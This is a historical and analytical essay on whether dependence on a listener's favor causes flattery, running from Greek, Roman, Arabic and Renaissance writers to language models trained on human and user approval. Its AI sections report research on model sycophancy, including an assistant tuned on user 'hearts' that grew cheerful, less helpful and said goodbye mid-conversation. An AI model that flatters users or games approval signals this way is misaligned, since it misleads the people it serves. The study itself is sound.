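# Flattery and dependence on the listener's favor, from patrons to AI trained on approval

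## The claim that dependence causes flattery, and how AI models are trained on approval

Flattery is praise or agreement given to please the listener, whether or not it is warranted. Since antiquity, many writers have argued that people flatter because they depend on the goodwill of the person they address. Their typical example is the scholar who lives in a rich man's house and praises his host's bad verses at dinner. A modern counterpart would be a chatbot that calls a user's plan to open an umbrella shop in a desert town bold and well timed. The chatbot doesn't depend on the user for food or lodging, but its makers adjusted it over many rounds toward answers that people rated highly, so it seems that the old explanation might apply here too.

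Lucian's *De mercede* (translated 1905) is a second-century satire on learned men who take paid posts in great houses. The patron recites his own poetry or history throughout the meal, and the scholar must keep inventing new compliments. If his praise falters, it is taken as envy or even treason. His salary comes in tiny sums, and he gets black looks if he asks for it. *De mercede* advises him to flatter the patron and then court the steward too, presumably because the steward handles the money. Lucian does not say whether a scholar with his own income would have praised the patron's work any less, and the claim that dependence causes flattery depends on that comparison.

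### Terms

A speaker depends on a listener's favor when the listener decides the speaker's rewards. A patron is a richer or more powerful person who supports others in return for service, loyalty or praise. Frank speech, in Greek *parrhesia*, means saying openly what the listener may not want to hear, for the listener's good. It differs from flattery in its aim and only sometimes in its content. A frank friend will praise good verses, but a scholar who praises them only to get his dinner is flattering.

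Flattery by language models is now usually called sycophancy, meaning a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user beyond what truth or good judgment supports. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to the Greek for "fig" and "show" and to Athenians who used false accusations for personal advantage, and points out that this history assumes a human being with a motive. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) collects five modern dictionary entries, most of which describe someone who praises the powerful to get something from them. Because such definitions already include dependence, testing whether dependence causes flattery requires a definition that leaves out the hope of gain.

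Researchers who measure sycophancy in models mostly leave out motive. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and defines a model's sycophancy as the share of its answers that endorse the belief. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) widens the idea to "inappropriate agreement", which includes validating a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction or resistance. On either definition, a model can be sycophantic even if nothing in it aims to please anyone. Batzner and colleagues prefer a plainer term, such as "agreeableness bias", when nobody has checked how people perceive the answers.

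Rehani and colleagues asked 877 people across three studies to rate chatbot conversations, and the ratings fell into three related components: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Excitement was associated with favorable impressions of the chatbot, and obsequiousness with unfavorable ones. So listeners do not like every kind of flattery, and a speaker who depends on their approval would do well to be enthusiastic without fawning.

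### How a model is trained on approval

Approval training is any training that makes a model more likely to give answers people rate highly. Its standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, the version that set the pattern for later ones. It was built at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT.

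Developers first train a model to predict text. They run it through an enormous quantity of writing, have it predict each next piece of a word, and adjust its internal numbers to make the right guess more likely. The result is a base model, which continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large base model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia. A comparable model that has gone through the later stages of training gives his name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

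In the next stage, about 40 contractors hired by OpenAI wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the developers trained the model to imitate those responses. This taught the model the form of an answer, but imitation alone could not teach it to distinguish a good answer from a slightly better one.

The contractors ranked four to nine answers from the model to each prompt, from best to worst. A ranking of four answers gives 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so the 33,000 prompts in this dataset produced many judgments that one answer was better than another.

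The developers then trained a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgments. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. If two answers differ in score by *d*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). That is 50 percent when the scores are equal, about 73 percent when they differ by 1, and about 88 percent when they differ by 2. Training raises the score of the answer the rater chose relative to the other answer's, so the truth of an answer affects its score only to the extent that raters noticed it and cared.

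Reinforcement learning is the last step. The model writes answers to new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read these answers. The reward model only roughly approximates the raters' judgments, so optimizing too hard for its score produces badly written text that still scores well. To limit this, training includes a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its state after training on the example answers.

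Training on approval does not have to make a model less truthful. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for its predecessor, GPT-3. OpenAI had told its contractors to consider truthfulness, and people often prefer a correct answer when they can recognize it. Problems should appear when the more pleasing answer is less true and the rater either cannot tell or does not mind.

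RLHF is also now only part of a model's later training. Lambert describes it alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the mathematics is right or the code runs. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's rewards take into account, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. A present-day model therefore depends partly on approval, to an extent its developers set.

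### Raters and users

The claim concerns a listener who controls the speaker's reward. In RLHF the person who controls the reward is often somebody else.

Ouyang and colleagues say that the contractors who rated their model's responses were not the users who wrote the prompts, and that a contractor might misread what a user wanted. A contractor who reads a stranger's plan for an umbrella shop has no pride at stake in it. If dependence causes flattery as simply as the claim supposes, a model trained on these ratings should come to suit the contractors' tastes. The user's vanity should affect the model only indirectly, when a contractor rewards what he imagines the user would enjoy.

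Raters can also write the prompts. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to hold conversations with a model and choose, at each turn, the better of two replies. The crowdworkers had no connection to the product, but the replies they rated were addressed to them. The researchers told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. Lambert, crediting the researcher John Schulman, lists as an open question whether the person who writes the prompt should rate the answers at all, given the risk of sycophancy. Separating the two roles is awkward in a long conversation, because it has to continue in real time from the reply somebody chose.

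Training on user feedback most closely resembles dependence on a patron, because the ratings, usually a thumbs-up or a heart, come from the person the model answered. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict which replies would get a heart from the user, as roughly one message in a thousand did. They then trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in how much weight this prediction carried. In a live test, the version with the most weight received 28 percent more hearts than the version with none. Its tone became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score, from a separate reward model trained on expert ratings, fell by 16 percent. It also began saying goodbye in the middle of conversations, because users had tended to leave hearts on farewells. The moderate version received 9.7 percent more hearts,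 and its helpfulness score fell by 4 percent.

User approval had a visible effect there, although a more cheerful tone is not the same as agreement with a false belief. Another Meta team was wary of the same kind of signal. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) kept trained annotators as the main source of reward for their social chatbots. They judged predictions of users' reactions unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, partly because thumbs-up cluster at the end of a chat, where pleasantries are common. But the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, not how frank they were. Moving the reward from users to paid raters changes little if the raters are told to think like a user who wants to be entertained.

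Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared human choices in three public datasets. For each dataset, they took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the user's role | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
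| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public comparing models | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, for a study of diverse values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. The 23-point gap among Arena voters when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim stands out, and it fits the idea that people reward agreement most readily in their own conversations. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and available answers, so the table cannot show that the difference arose because raters were judging their own conversations.

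### What the claim predicts

Put so that it could turn out false, the claim makes three predictions.

The claim predicts that flattery rises when the listener controls the speaker's reward. To test it, one would keep the speaker, the listener and the verses the same and change only who pays the speaker. For a model, this means training one copy on users' approval and another without it, or varying the weight given to approval, as Han and colleagues did. The prediction also assumes that the listener likes being flattered, since a patron who paid for criticism would presumably get criticism. Its defenders often leave this assumption unstated.

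A flatterer's praise changes with the listener's opinion. If the patron starts calling his own epic juvenile, the scholar who flatters him would soon find faults in it too. A flattering chatbot would judge the same business plan more kindly when the user says he is proud of it than when he says he has doubts. This distinguishes flattery from general cheerfulness, since a cheerful chatbot would praise the plan either way.

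If dependence causes flattery, flattery should fall when the reward comes from someone else or depends on the truth. The scholar should flatter less if the city pays his salary, or if he is paid for each metrical error he finds. The equivalent changes for a model are to have its answers rated by someone with no stake in the question or checked by a program. If the praise doesn't decrease after such a change, something other than dependence is sustaining it.

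### Rival explanations

A rival explanation places the cause in the listener. Plutarch, whom people often cite for the view that flatterers are dependents, also named the listener's self-love as a root of flattery. A vain man hears praise as good judgment and invites more of it, from equals and inferiors. If this explanation is right, flattery should vary with the listener's appetite for praise and continue even when he has nothing to give. The two causes can also work together, since self-love would explain why a patron pays for praise and dependence would explain why a scholar supplies it.

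A speaker may also give praise simply to be pleasant, as many people do when they compliment a stranger's cooking with no thought of a second invitation. His praise will still follow the listener's opinion, so evidence that praise tracks opinion does not distinguish him from a speaker who depends on the listener. But if he only wants to be pleasant, his compliments should not increase when the listener gains control of his income or decrease when the listener loses it.

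Models may also flatter by imitation. Human writing is full of agreement, courtesy and encouragement, and a text predictor trained on it may continue a proud user's message in the same tone before anyone has rated its replies. Models also copy the style of the current conversation. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text their reward model scored, so that emojis could not raise the score, yet the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute the rise to the style of earlier turns in the conversation. If imitation fully explained flattery, a base model should flatter about as much as the assistant made from it.

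Shapira and colleagues give a reason to expect that both imitation and approval contribute to flattery. In their analysis, reinforcement learning changes how often a model gives answers that the base model could already produce. Agreement therefore grows when the reward favors it, but barely changes if the base model almost never agrees with the user's error. The model would then learn agreeable answers through imitation, and training on approval would make them more frequent. Shapira and colleagues also describe the earlier evidence that RLHF increases sycophancy as mostly observational, which makes the effect of the reward hard to separate from that of the training algorithm.

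Old testimony can show what observers noticed and how they explained it, but it cannot rule out rival explanations. Formal models can show what follows from stated assumptions, but not whether those assumptions are true. Controlled studies of people, AI models and users can show what changes when one condition changes, though the results may not carry over to real courts and products. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows what happened once in a product at full scale, but its cause cannot be isolated from that incident alone because several things changed at once. Trials of remedies can show whether a different reward reduces flattery, but a successful remedy does not prove what caused the flattery. Philosophical argument can help clarify whether "dependence" means the same thing for a courtier and a program, but it cannot establish on its own how any speaker actually behaves.

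## What Greek and Roman writers said about why people flatter

### Learning what pleases

In Plato's *Republic* (fourth century BC, translated 1930), Socrates describes a man who keeps a large, strong animal. By living with it for a long time, the keeper learns how to approach it, what makes it savage or gentle, and which sounds soothe or enrage it. He then calls this knowledge wisdom and begins to teach it. He uses "good" for whatever pleases the animal and "bad" for whatever annoys it, and he can't explain either word in any other way.

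The animal stands for the public, and the keeper for the sophists, private teachers who worked for pay. Plato complains that they taught only the opinions the crowd already held. The keeper has no standard for verses except the animal's reaction. He is not quite a liar, because a liar would know that the verses were bad and praise them anyway. A reward model is similar to the keeper because it learns which answers raters preferred and has no separate measure of which answers were good.

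According to Plato, crowds in assemblies, courts and theaters applaud and jeer so loudly that a young man comes to share their view of what is honorable. If that fails, they can fine him, take away his civic rights or kill him. The punishments fit the idea that people flatter those whose favor they depend on, since the crowd decides what happens to him. The applause and jeers may instead change what he believes, so that he agrees sincerely.

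Plato also thought that speakers had some control over this. He says that a poet or politician who gives the crowd more authority over himself than he must will be forced to produce what it likes. This comes close to saying that dependence causes flattery, and it suggests that more dependence causes more flattery. A little later, though, Plato describes a gifted boy, rich and handsome, from a great city. His relatives and fellow citizens flatter him for the power he will have as a man, though he has nothing to give them yet. The claim covers them only if dependence includes hoping for future benefits as well as relying on present ones.

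### Gain, character and the wish for honor

Aristotle, in Book 4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, described people who praise everything and never object, because they think they must not pain anyone they meet. He calls those with no further aim obsequious, and those who do it for money, or for the things money buys, flatterers. An obsequious man and a flatterer might say the same things about a host's verses at dinner. Their opposite is the quarrelsome man, who objects to everything. Aristotle places a third kind of person between these extremes, who behaves like a good friend but without the affection. He prefers to please, but he will cause a little pain when going along would bring serious harm or disgrace.

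These definitions make "flatterers flatter for gain" true by the meaning of the word, so it isn't evidence about what causes flattery. The obsequious man is better evidence, because he wants nothing for his praise, yet he too is a flatterer if flattery means any praise given to please the listener. Aristotle evidently thought such people common enough to need a name. A host could tell the two men apart if he stopped feeding them, because the obsequious one would keep praising the verses.

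Theophrastus, Aristotle's pupil, kept gain in the definition of flattery. In a character sketch that *An emblem for the text* reprints, he calls flattery a kind of companionship that degrades the flatterer but profits him. His flatterer walks beside a patron and asks whether the patron has noticed how people look at him. He says that more than thirty men were sitting in the Stoa yesterday, and when somebody asked who was the foremost man in Athens, they all began and ended with the patron's name. Then he picks a bit of wool off the patron's coat. He cleverly passes the compliment off as other people's opinion, so that he seems only to be bringing news.

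Aristotle explains why flatterers are servile in his chapter on magnanimity, or greatness of soul. The great-souled man deserves great honor and knows it. Hardly anything else seems great to him, so he rarely admires people or asks them for favors. He is ashamed to receive benefits, because the receiver ranks below the giver. He speaks openly, because hiding his feelings would mean caring less for truth than for what people will think. He cannot let his life revolve around anyone but a friend, because that would be slavish. Flatterers do live that way, so Aristotle calls them all servile.

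Aristotle is mostly talking about character here, though the passage can be read as a claim about dependence. He adds that people without self-respect are flatterers. *Of high-mindedness*, another translation of the chapter, has "men of low natures become flatterers". On that view, a servile man looks for somebody to serve and would flatter in any household. It might equally be that living off a patron makes a man servile. Both accounts predict the same behavior, so to tell them apart one would have to see how a magnanimous man behaves when he depends on a patron. Aristotle does give circumstances a small role. He says that good birth, wealth and power make people more magnanimous, but that without virtue they only make them insolent.

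In Book 8 of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle explains why most people like flattery. They want honor, and being loved feels close to being honored, so they would rather be loved than love. The flatterer is a friend of lower standing, or pretends to be one, and seems to give more love than he gets. Aristotle adds that people enjoy honor from the powerful because they expect favors to follow, and from good and knowledgeable people because it confirms what they already think of themselves. A poor guest cannot promise his host any favors, so his compliments presumably offer a weaker form of that confirmation. The claim that people flatter because they depend on the listener's favor needs some explanation like this, because a guest who lives on a rich man's favor has a reason to flatter only if the rich man enjoys it.

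### The flatterer within

About four centuries later, Plutarch began his account of flattery with the listener's self-love in *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* (translated 1927), or *How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend*. He addressed the essay to Philopappus, a descendant of the kings of Commagene and a patron of art and literature. Plutarch argued that everyone loves himself and love is blind about what it loves, so each man judges himself badly and imagines that he has the good qualities he would like to have. He is therefore his own first and greatest flatterer, and he welcomes an outsider who praises him as a witness who confirms his own opinion.

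Seneca, like Plutarch, thought people flatter themselves. In a passage quoted in *His Own Greatest Flatterer* (2011), he asks who, even in a crowd of admirers praising him, does not flatter himself more than they do. Because Plutarch sees self-flattery as the problem, he tells Philopappus to go through his own faults one by one, so that praise will sound wrong to him. He says Alexander the Great doubted the people who called him a god because he still needed sleep and desired women. Plutarch's advice does not include changing how a great man pays or feeds the people around him.

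Yet Plutarch also supplied the best-known image for the claim that flatterers seek out people whose favor they depend on. He compares them to vermin, which leave a dying man because the blood they feed on is losing its vitality. Flatterers likewise crowd around fame and power and slip away when these are gone. He says they ignore poor or obscure people but infest great houses and sometimes bring down kingdoms. This comes close to a controlled comparison, since the listener is presumably no less vain than before, but he has lost his power and the flattery has stopped. If self-love were enough to attract flatterers, some of them should have stayed. However, Plutarch names no example here, and a ruined man loses honest visitors too.

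Plutarch disagrees with the usual view of who flatterers are. He says most people think of poor table guests who start talking as soon as the servants bring water for washing hands. One of them was Melanthius, a parasite of the tyrant Alexander of Pherae. When people asked Melanthius how the tyrant had died, he said that the blade went through Alexander's ribs and into his own belly. People can recognize a flatterer like him without reading an essay on the subject.

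Plutarch worried about the flatterer who, in an older translation titled *How to know a flatterer from a friend*, "never haunts your kitchen". This flatterer stays sober, takes an interest in your business and your secrets, and plays the friend with the gravity of a tragic actor. Somebody had applied to flatterers some verses about a creature that is all belly, but Plutarch says those lines describe a parasite.

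Plutarch therefore supports only part of the dependence claim. He agrees that flatterers want something and follow whoever can provide it, but he doesn't say that poverty makes people flatter or that dependents are the worst flatterers. He sets aside the hungry dependent as too easy a case, so he is a poor source for the view that flatterers are hungry dependents. He also thinks flatterers would succeed much less if their listeners knew themselves better.

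His distinction also gives a reason to doubt other people's evidence. If hungry guests flatter clumsily and comfortable courtiers flatter well, observers will notice only the guests' flattery. They will conclude that hunger makes people flatter, even if both groups do it equally often.

### A test for flattery

Plutarch had no use for a friend who nodded whenever he nodded, since his shadow did that better. Because a skilled flatterer looks like a friend, Plutarch suggests pretending to change your mind to see whether he changes with you. If you criticize one of your friends, the flatterer will say that he came to dislike the man long ago. If you praise the same friend on another day, he will be delighted for him. If you announce that you are leaving public life, he will agree that you both should have left sooner. If you then say that you are going back, he will tell you that a quiet life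 is pleasant but inglorious.

Researchers now test language models for flattery by varying only the listener's stated opinion. According to Plutarch, the court of Dionysius, the tyrant of Syracuse, once went through such a test by accident. When Dionysius was passionate about philosophy, so many people drew geometrical figures that dust filled the palace. After he fell out with Plato and went back to wine and women, everyone else lost interest in geometry too.

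The test detects flattery but not its cause, since Aristotle's obsequious man would fail it as badly as the paid flatterer. An honest friend might also fail it once or twice, if he trusts your judgment and thinks you have learned something new. To tell such a friend from a flatterer, Plutarch looks at what the person copies. A friend will join you in good things and resist bad ones, while a flatterer copies your faults more eagerly than your virtues. When Dionysius's eyesight was failing, his flatterers imitated him by bumping into one another at dinner and knocking over the dishes.

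A skilled flatterer can also learn to disagree. Plutarch compares him to a cook who adds something bitter so that a sweet dish won't cloy. The flatterer scolds his patron for some trifle, and the scolding passes for honesty. He can also contradict what a listener says in order to support what he wants. In Plutarch's example, a man has promised a friend money and wants to back out but is ashamed to. The flatterer tells him to be careful with his purse, since he has so many mouths to feed. Because this goes against the man's promise, a test based only on stated opinions might record it as frank advice, even though it supports his wish. Plutarch suggests that people who know their weak points, such as greed or cowardice, will notice who keeps encouraging those weaknesses.

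Plutarch says that real frankness hurts and heals, like honey on a sore, and that it must be free of self-interest. If a man seems to have a private grievance, his listener will think he is criticizing out of anger. In Homer, Agamemnon has no patience with fairly mild criticism from Achilles, who seems angry on his own account, but accepts much harsher words from Odysseus, who is speaking for Greece. Plato also spoke on someone else's behalf when he was on bad terms with Dionysius and asked for an interview. Dionysius expected a long complaint, but Plato told him that Aeschines, a follower of Socrates, had sailed to Sicily to do him good and that nobody was paying Aeschines any attention. Dionysius embraced Plato and afterwards treated Aeschines with honor.

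Plutarch's rule partly resembles the dependence claim, since in both cases the speaker's private stake makes his words less trustworthy. But Plutarch mainly wants to persuade the listener to accept the criticism, and the private interest in his examples is resentment, not pay. His rule would cover a dependent who keeps quiet about a patron's vices for the sake of dinner only if it were extended from blame to praise. That extension seems fair, but Plutarch doesn't make it in this passage.

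### The salaried scholar

Lucian's *The Dependent Scholar* (*De mercede*) follows the whole career of a scholar who is the kind of poor guest Plutarch dismissed. Lucian says he had never held such a post himself. He relied on men who still held one and on men who had escaped. He suspected that the escaped men left out the worst parts from shame, so he added whatever he could reasonably infer.

Lucian starts with the reasons scholars give for taking the job. Many plead poverty, but he replies that their wages all go on necessities and leave them as poor as before. Others say they are too old or ill for ordinary work, but he answers that this work needs excellent health. According to Lucian, they really take the job because they want luxuries such as gold plate and rich dinners, and some also want to be seen with well-born men out of vanity. He says they could have lived on lupines and wild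 herbs, so he traces their dependence to their own desires.

To get in, the scholar rises early and stands outside the great man's house, tips the servant whose job is to remember visitors' names, and dresses in the patron's favorite colors. For days the patron doesn't look at him. Then the patron suddenly asks who was king of the Achaeans, and the scholar is so nervous that he answers "A thousand sail". If somebody influential introduces him, he gets a proper examination with rivals in the room. He watches the patron's face throughout, and his hopes rise when he thinks he sees a smile. Plato's keeper learned his animal's moods by paying similar attention, though he had less at stake.

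At the first dinner the scholar is the guest of honor. Much of his admiration is real, because he has never seen such things. He is soon drunk and miserable, and while a famous musician plays, he forces himself to praise a performance he has not heard. The next morning the patron tells him to treat everything in the house as his own, says that a man of culture is above money, and asks him to name his salary. The scholar is too embarrassed to answer and leaves it to the patron, who asks an old friend to decide. The friend, who has been a toady since his youth, names a tiny sum and remarks that other people would pay for the privilege.

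After that the scholar discovers what his employer wanted. The patron has no interest in Homer, but a man with a long beard and a Greek cloak looks good in his retinue. At dinner the scholar drops to the worst seat, where he gets half a chicken and bad wine. When the mistress's favorite dances, the scholar has to lead the applause and add a compliment after everyone else has gone quiet, because a slave may report that he alone withheld praise. At this stage he must also praise the patron's own work when the patron recites it. Eventually, worn out and suffering from gout, he loses his post on some false charge. Nobody else will hire him at his age, so the longer he has stayed, the harder it has become to leave.

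Lucian's story fits the claim fairly well. As the scholar loses his alternatives, his honest wonder gives way to calculated compliments. The story comes closest to a comparison with his earlier life when he lies awake complaining that he is untrained in flattery and has to compete with professionals. This suggests that he did not flatter much before he needed a patron, and that need did not make him good at it, since he thinks his smiles only disgust the patron. But Lucian invented this complaint for a character who is partly a warning, so it is evidence of what Lucian found believable.

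### Patrons whom people called friends

Historians give a less lurid picture of these relationships. According to Konstan's *Friendship and Patronage*, clients in the late Roman Republic were supposed to vote for their patron when he ran for office, and he was supposed to help them in court. Polite Romans seem to have avoided the words "patron" and "client" and said "friend" instead, even when one man was far richer. Konstan thinks some of these friendships were real. He points to Horace, who by his own account was a freedman's son. Horace waited nine months after a first interview before the literary patron Maecenas invited him into his circle, and he later wrote of Maecenas with evident affection. The historian Richard Saller had argued in 1989 that calling such bonds friendship is misleading, because Romans never forgot who ranked above whom. Konstan answers that the Latin word for friendship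 kept its sense of a voluntary, affectionate tie, so its use between patrons and clients is unavoidably ambiguous.

The dispute matters for anyone trying to find flattery in Latin texts. Konstan also reports that extravagant expressions of goodwill were a matter of etiquette, even between equals. Cicero tells his closest friend that the two of them never try to ingratiate themselves with each other, then swears effusively that he cannot bear to be away from him. So a client's warm letter to his patron may be following a convention, as a modern letter does when it begins with "Dear", rather than flattering him.

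Crook, in *Fictive-friendship and the Fourth Gospel* (2011), agrees with Saller and focuses on frank speech. Ancient writers thought that friends had to be free to speak their minds, which usually required equal status. Where status was unequal, Crook argues, people used the word "friend" to hide a dependence they found shameful. Cicero says that wealthy men found it as bitter as death to be called clients. Crook goes a little too far in saying that inequality "necessarily" removes frank speech, since Crook admits in the same article that frankness could appear in unequal relationships. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that inequality makes frankness risky. Horace warned a young man called Lollius that only people who had never courted a powerful friend thought it pleasant.

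One of Crook's examples shows how readily observers assumed that dependents flatter. In a story by Xenophon, Socrates advises his rich friend Crito to find somebody to protect him from blackmailers. Crito chooses Archedemus, who is eloquent but poor, and rewards him with corn, wine, wool and invitations to dinner. Archedemus does the job so well that Crito's friends want to use him too. His enemies then mock him as a flatterer, but Crook's account only mentions him attacking Crito's opponents, not praising anyone. People apparently knew that he lived on a rich man's gifts and assumed he flattered him. If that happened often, some of the ancient testimony that dependents flatter may be little more than insults based on the same assumption.

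Konstan's survey also includes poets with and without money of their own. Naevius, an outsider with a precarious position in Rome, seems to have gone to prison for mocking the powerful Metellus family. Catullus, whose family was distinguished enough to entertain Julius Caesar, attacked both Caesar and Pompey freely. Both poets were frank, but Naevius seems to have suffered more for it. Under Augustus, several poets who did not want to write epics about the emperor's victories said that their talents were too small for such great deeds, which let them refuse the commission and flatter him in the same poem.

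### Rich flatterers and frank guests

Rich men were also described as flatterers, which suggests that poverty was not the only cause of flattery. Plutarch's prime example of a flatterer is the Athenian general Alcibiades, who kept a racing stable at home. In Sparta he cropped his hair and bathed in cold water, in Thrace he drank hard, and with the Persian governor Tissaphernes he lived in luxury. Pliny the Younger, a Roman consul, was himself a patron, rich enough to help pay for the poet Martial's journey home to Spain. Konstan still finds Pliny's official letters to the emperor Trajan obsequiously dependent on Trajan's judgment, and also finds what looks like real warmth in them.

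These cases count against the claim that poverty makes people flatter, but they do little to weaken the claim that dependence on favor does. Alcibiades needed the goodwill of whichever people he was living among, and Pliny held his governorship from Trajan. Both depended on others for rank and safety, and no amount of money at home could replace the emperor's approval. It therefore seems better to define dependence by who controls the reward. But almost everyone wants something from somebody, so a defender of the claim can usually find a hidden favor after the fact. With Plutarch's courtiers, for example, the claim is hard to refute unless someone says beforehand which rewards count.

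Plato is the best counter-example to the claim that dependence always produces flattery. Plutarch says that he was the same man in Syracuse as in his school at Athens, and treated the tyrant Dionysius no differently from Dionysius's relative Dion. The example works only if Plato depended on Dionysius, and it is doubtful how far he did. Dionysius could refuse to see him and could certainly harm him, but Plato had a school to go back to and, at least in the story about Aeschines, asked for nothing for himself. A defender of the claim would say that Plato stayed frank because he needed so little, while an Aristotelian would say that his character explains why he needed so little.

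Other frank men did worse. Dion lost Dionysius's favor because he showed distress at the tyrant's faults, and Plutarch names two more advisers whose frankness ruined them with other kings. When Dionysius's court was discussing the best kind of bronze, Antiphon recommended the kind used in the statues of two famous tyrant-killers, and Dionysius had him executed. Flatterers also helped get rid of rivals. Medius, whom Plutarch calls the leader of Alexander's flatterers, told the others to slander good men freely because, he said, a scar remains even when the wound heals.

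This suggests that a court can fill with flatterers without any single speaker changing. If a king removes the people who contradict him, the ones who remain will be those who agreed with him from the start. The king would have selected these flatterers, but a visitor who saw that they all depended on him might conclude that dependence had corrupted them. Lucian's story can be read the same way, since his patrons choose their scholars by examination and throw them out when they no longer suit. The king's control over rewards is part of the explanation whether he selects flatterers or corrupts honest men, but the remedies would differ, because an independent income might free a frightened man to speak but would not change a man who was agreeable by nature.

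The ancient evidence can't separate these explanations, and it is weaker than the number of writers suggests, because they read one another. Plutarch builds his opening on quotations from Plato, and the *Republic*'s translator notes that Lucian imitated Plato too. Plutarch was also writing more than four hundred years after Plato's visits to Syracuse, and he reports the story of the dusty palace as hearsay. Crook argues that satirical exaggeration is funny only if it has some basis in reality, disagreeing with a scholar who denied that Juvenal's poems about mistreated clients were realistic at all. Crook is probably right. A Roman audience must have recognized the scholar who praises his patron's bad verses, but the joke could work just as well if such men were rare.

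These writers can establish that flattery existed, that people connected it with favor, and that some speakers stayed frank when it was dangerous. One reliable case of a frank dependent would refute the claim that dependence always produces flattery. Showing that dependence makes flattery more common would still require comparing dependents with people who had their own incomes. That comparison would have to include the guests who ate quietly and said nothing about their host's verses, who are the least likely to appear in anecdotes.

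## What later writers said about courts, patrons and dependence

### Rank and poverty in Ibn Khaldun

Ibn Khaldun, a historian born in Tunis in 1332, came close to the comparison that the Greek and Roman writers left out. In the *Muqaddimah*, the introduction to his universal history, he described people who rise by flattering their superiors alongside proud and skilled people who live on their own earnings. In Franz Rosenthal's English translation, the argument is in sections 5 to 7 of chapter five, on ways of making a living. A related passage on court poets is near the end of chapter six, on the sciences.

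Ibn Khaldun argues that a man's profit is the value of his work, so a man with only his own work to sell cannot earn much. A man of rank soon grows rich, because people who want his protection also farm, trade and run errands for him without pay. Ibn Khaldun adds that some pious scholars get rich in the same way while sitting at home, because people believe they serve God by working for them.

Ibn Khaldun argues that each class in a town has power over the classes below it, so a man can gain rank only with the support of someone in the next class up. He must flatter to get that support, because powerful men expect it. Ibn Khaldun concludes that most rich and happy people are obsequious. Proud people refuse to flatter. A learned scholar, a good scribe or a good poet assumes that other people need his skill and expects them to treat him accordingly. They resent his air of superiority and nobody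 gives him a rank, so he has to live on what his work earns, which is usually very little.

Unlike Lucian, who mocked scholars for flattering their patrons, Ibn Khaldun blames scholars who refuse to. He calls pride a fault and describes how it ruins great families. Once a dynasty is secure, the children of the men who helped build it rely on their fathers' achievements and look down on the ruler. The ruler comes to hate them and promotes commoners who flatter him and do whatever he asks.

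This explains why flatterers end up near rulers, but rulers may simply choose men who are already agreeable, as Dionysius may have done in Syracuse. Ibn Khaldun also describes dependents who do not flatter. The ruler pays judges, prayer leaders and muezzins, yet he says they are too proud of their work and too busy to humble themselves. When a friend doubted that such men rarely got rich, Ibn Khaldun convinced him with the salaries listed on some loose pages from the accounts of al-Ma'mun, a ninth-century caliph. The accounts don't record how judges behaved toward the caliph, though, and Ibn Khaldun, who later became a judge in Cairo, may have judged the profession too favorably.

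In the passage on poets, *People of rank are above cultivating poetry*, Ibn Khaldun describes how their patrons changed. The early caliphs rewarded poems in their honor according to the quality of the verse and the poet's standing, and Harun al-Rashid could tell good verse from bad. Later poets addressed non-Arab rulers who did not know Arabic, and wrote only to win their favor. Poetry became a kind of begging, and ambitious men came to despise it. Poets depended on patrons in both periods, so dependence alone cannot explain the decline; in his account, the difference was that the later patrons could not judge the poems they paid for.

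One of the poets he names, al-Mutanabbi, praised Kafur, the ruler of Egypt, while hoping for a governorship. He never got the post, and in 962 he left Egypt and wrote savage verses about Kafur. The poet and the ruler were the same, but the praise ended when the hope of reward did. By then al-Mutanabbi was angry, though, so his insults are no more reliable as a judgment of Kafur than his praise was.

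### Machiavelli's chosen advisers

In *The Prince*, written around 1513, Niccolò Machiavelli gives two reasons why princes have trouble getting honest advice. The first, which was also Plutarch's starting point, is that men are so pleased with themselves that flatterers easily deceive them. The second is that advisers look after their own interests unless something forces them to be honest.

Machiavelli argues that a prince can discourage flatterers only by letting people know that the truth does not offend him, but that he loses their respect if everybody may tell him the truth. The prince should therefore choose a few wise men and let only them speak freely, and only about what he asks. He should ask them about everything, and the more freely they speak, the more he should favor them. If he learns that somebody has kept the truth from him, he should show anger. Then he should make up his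 own mind and stick to his decision. Machiavelli contrasts this with the emperor Maximilian, who consulted nobody. When his plans became known, the men around him talked him out of them, so he undid one day what he had done the day before.

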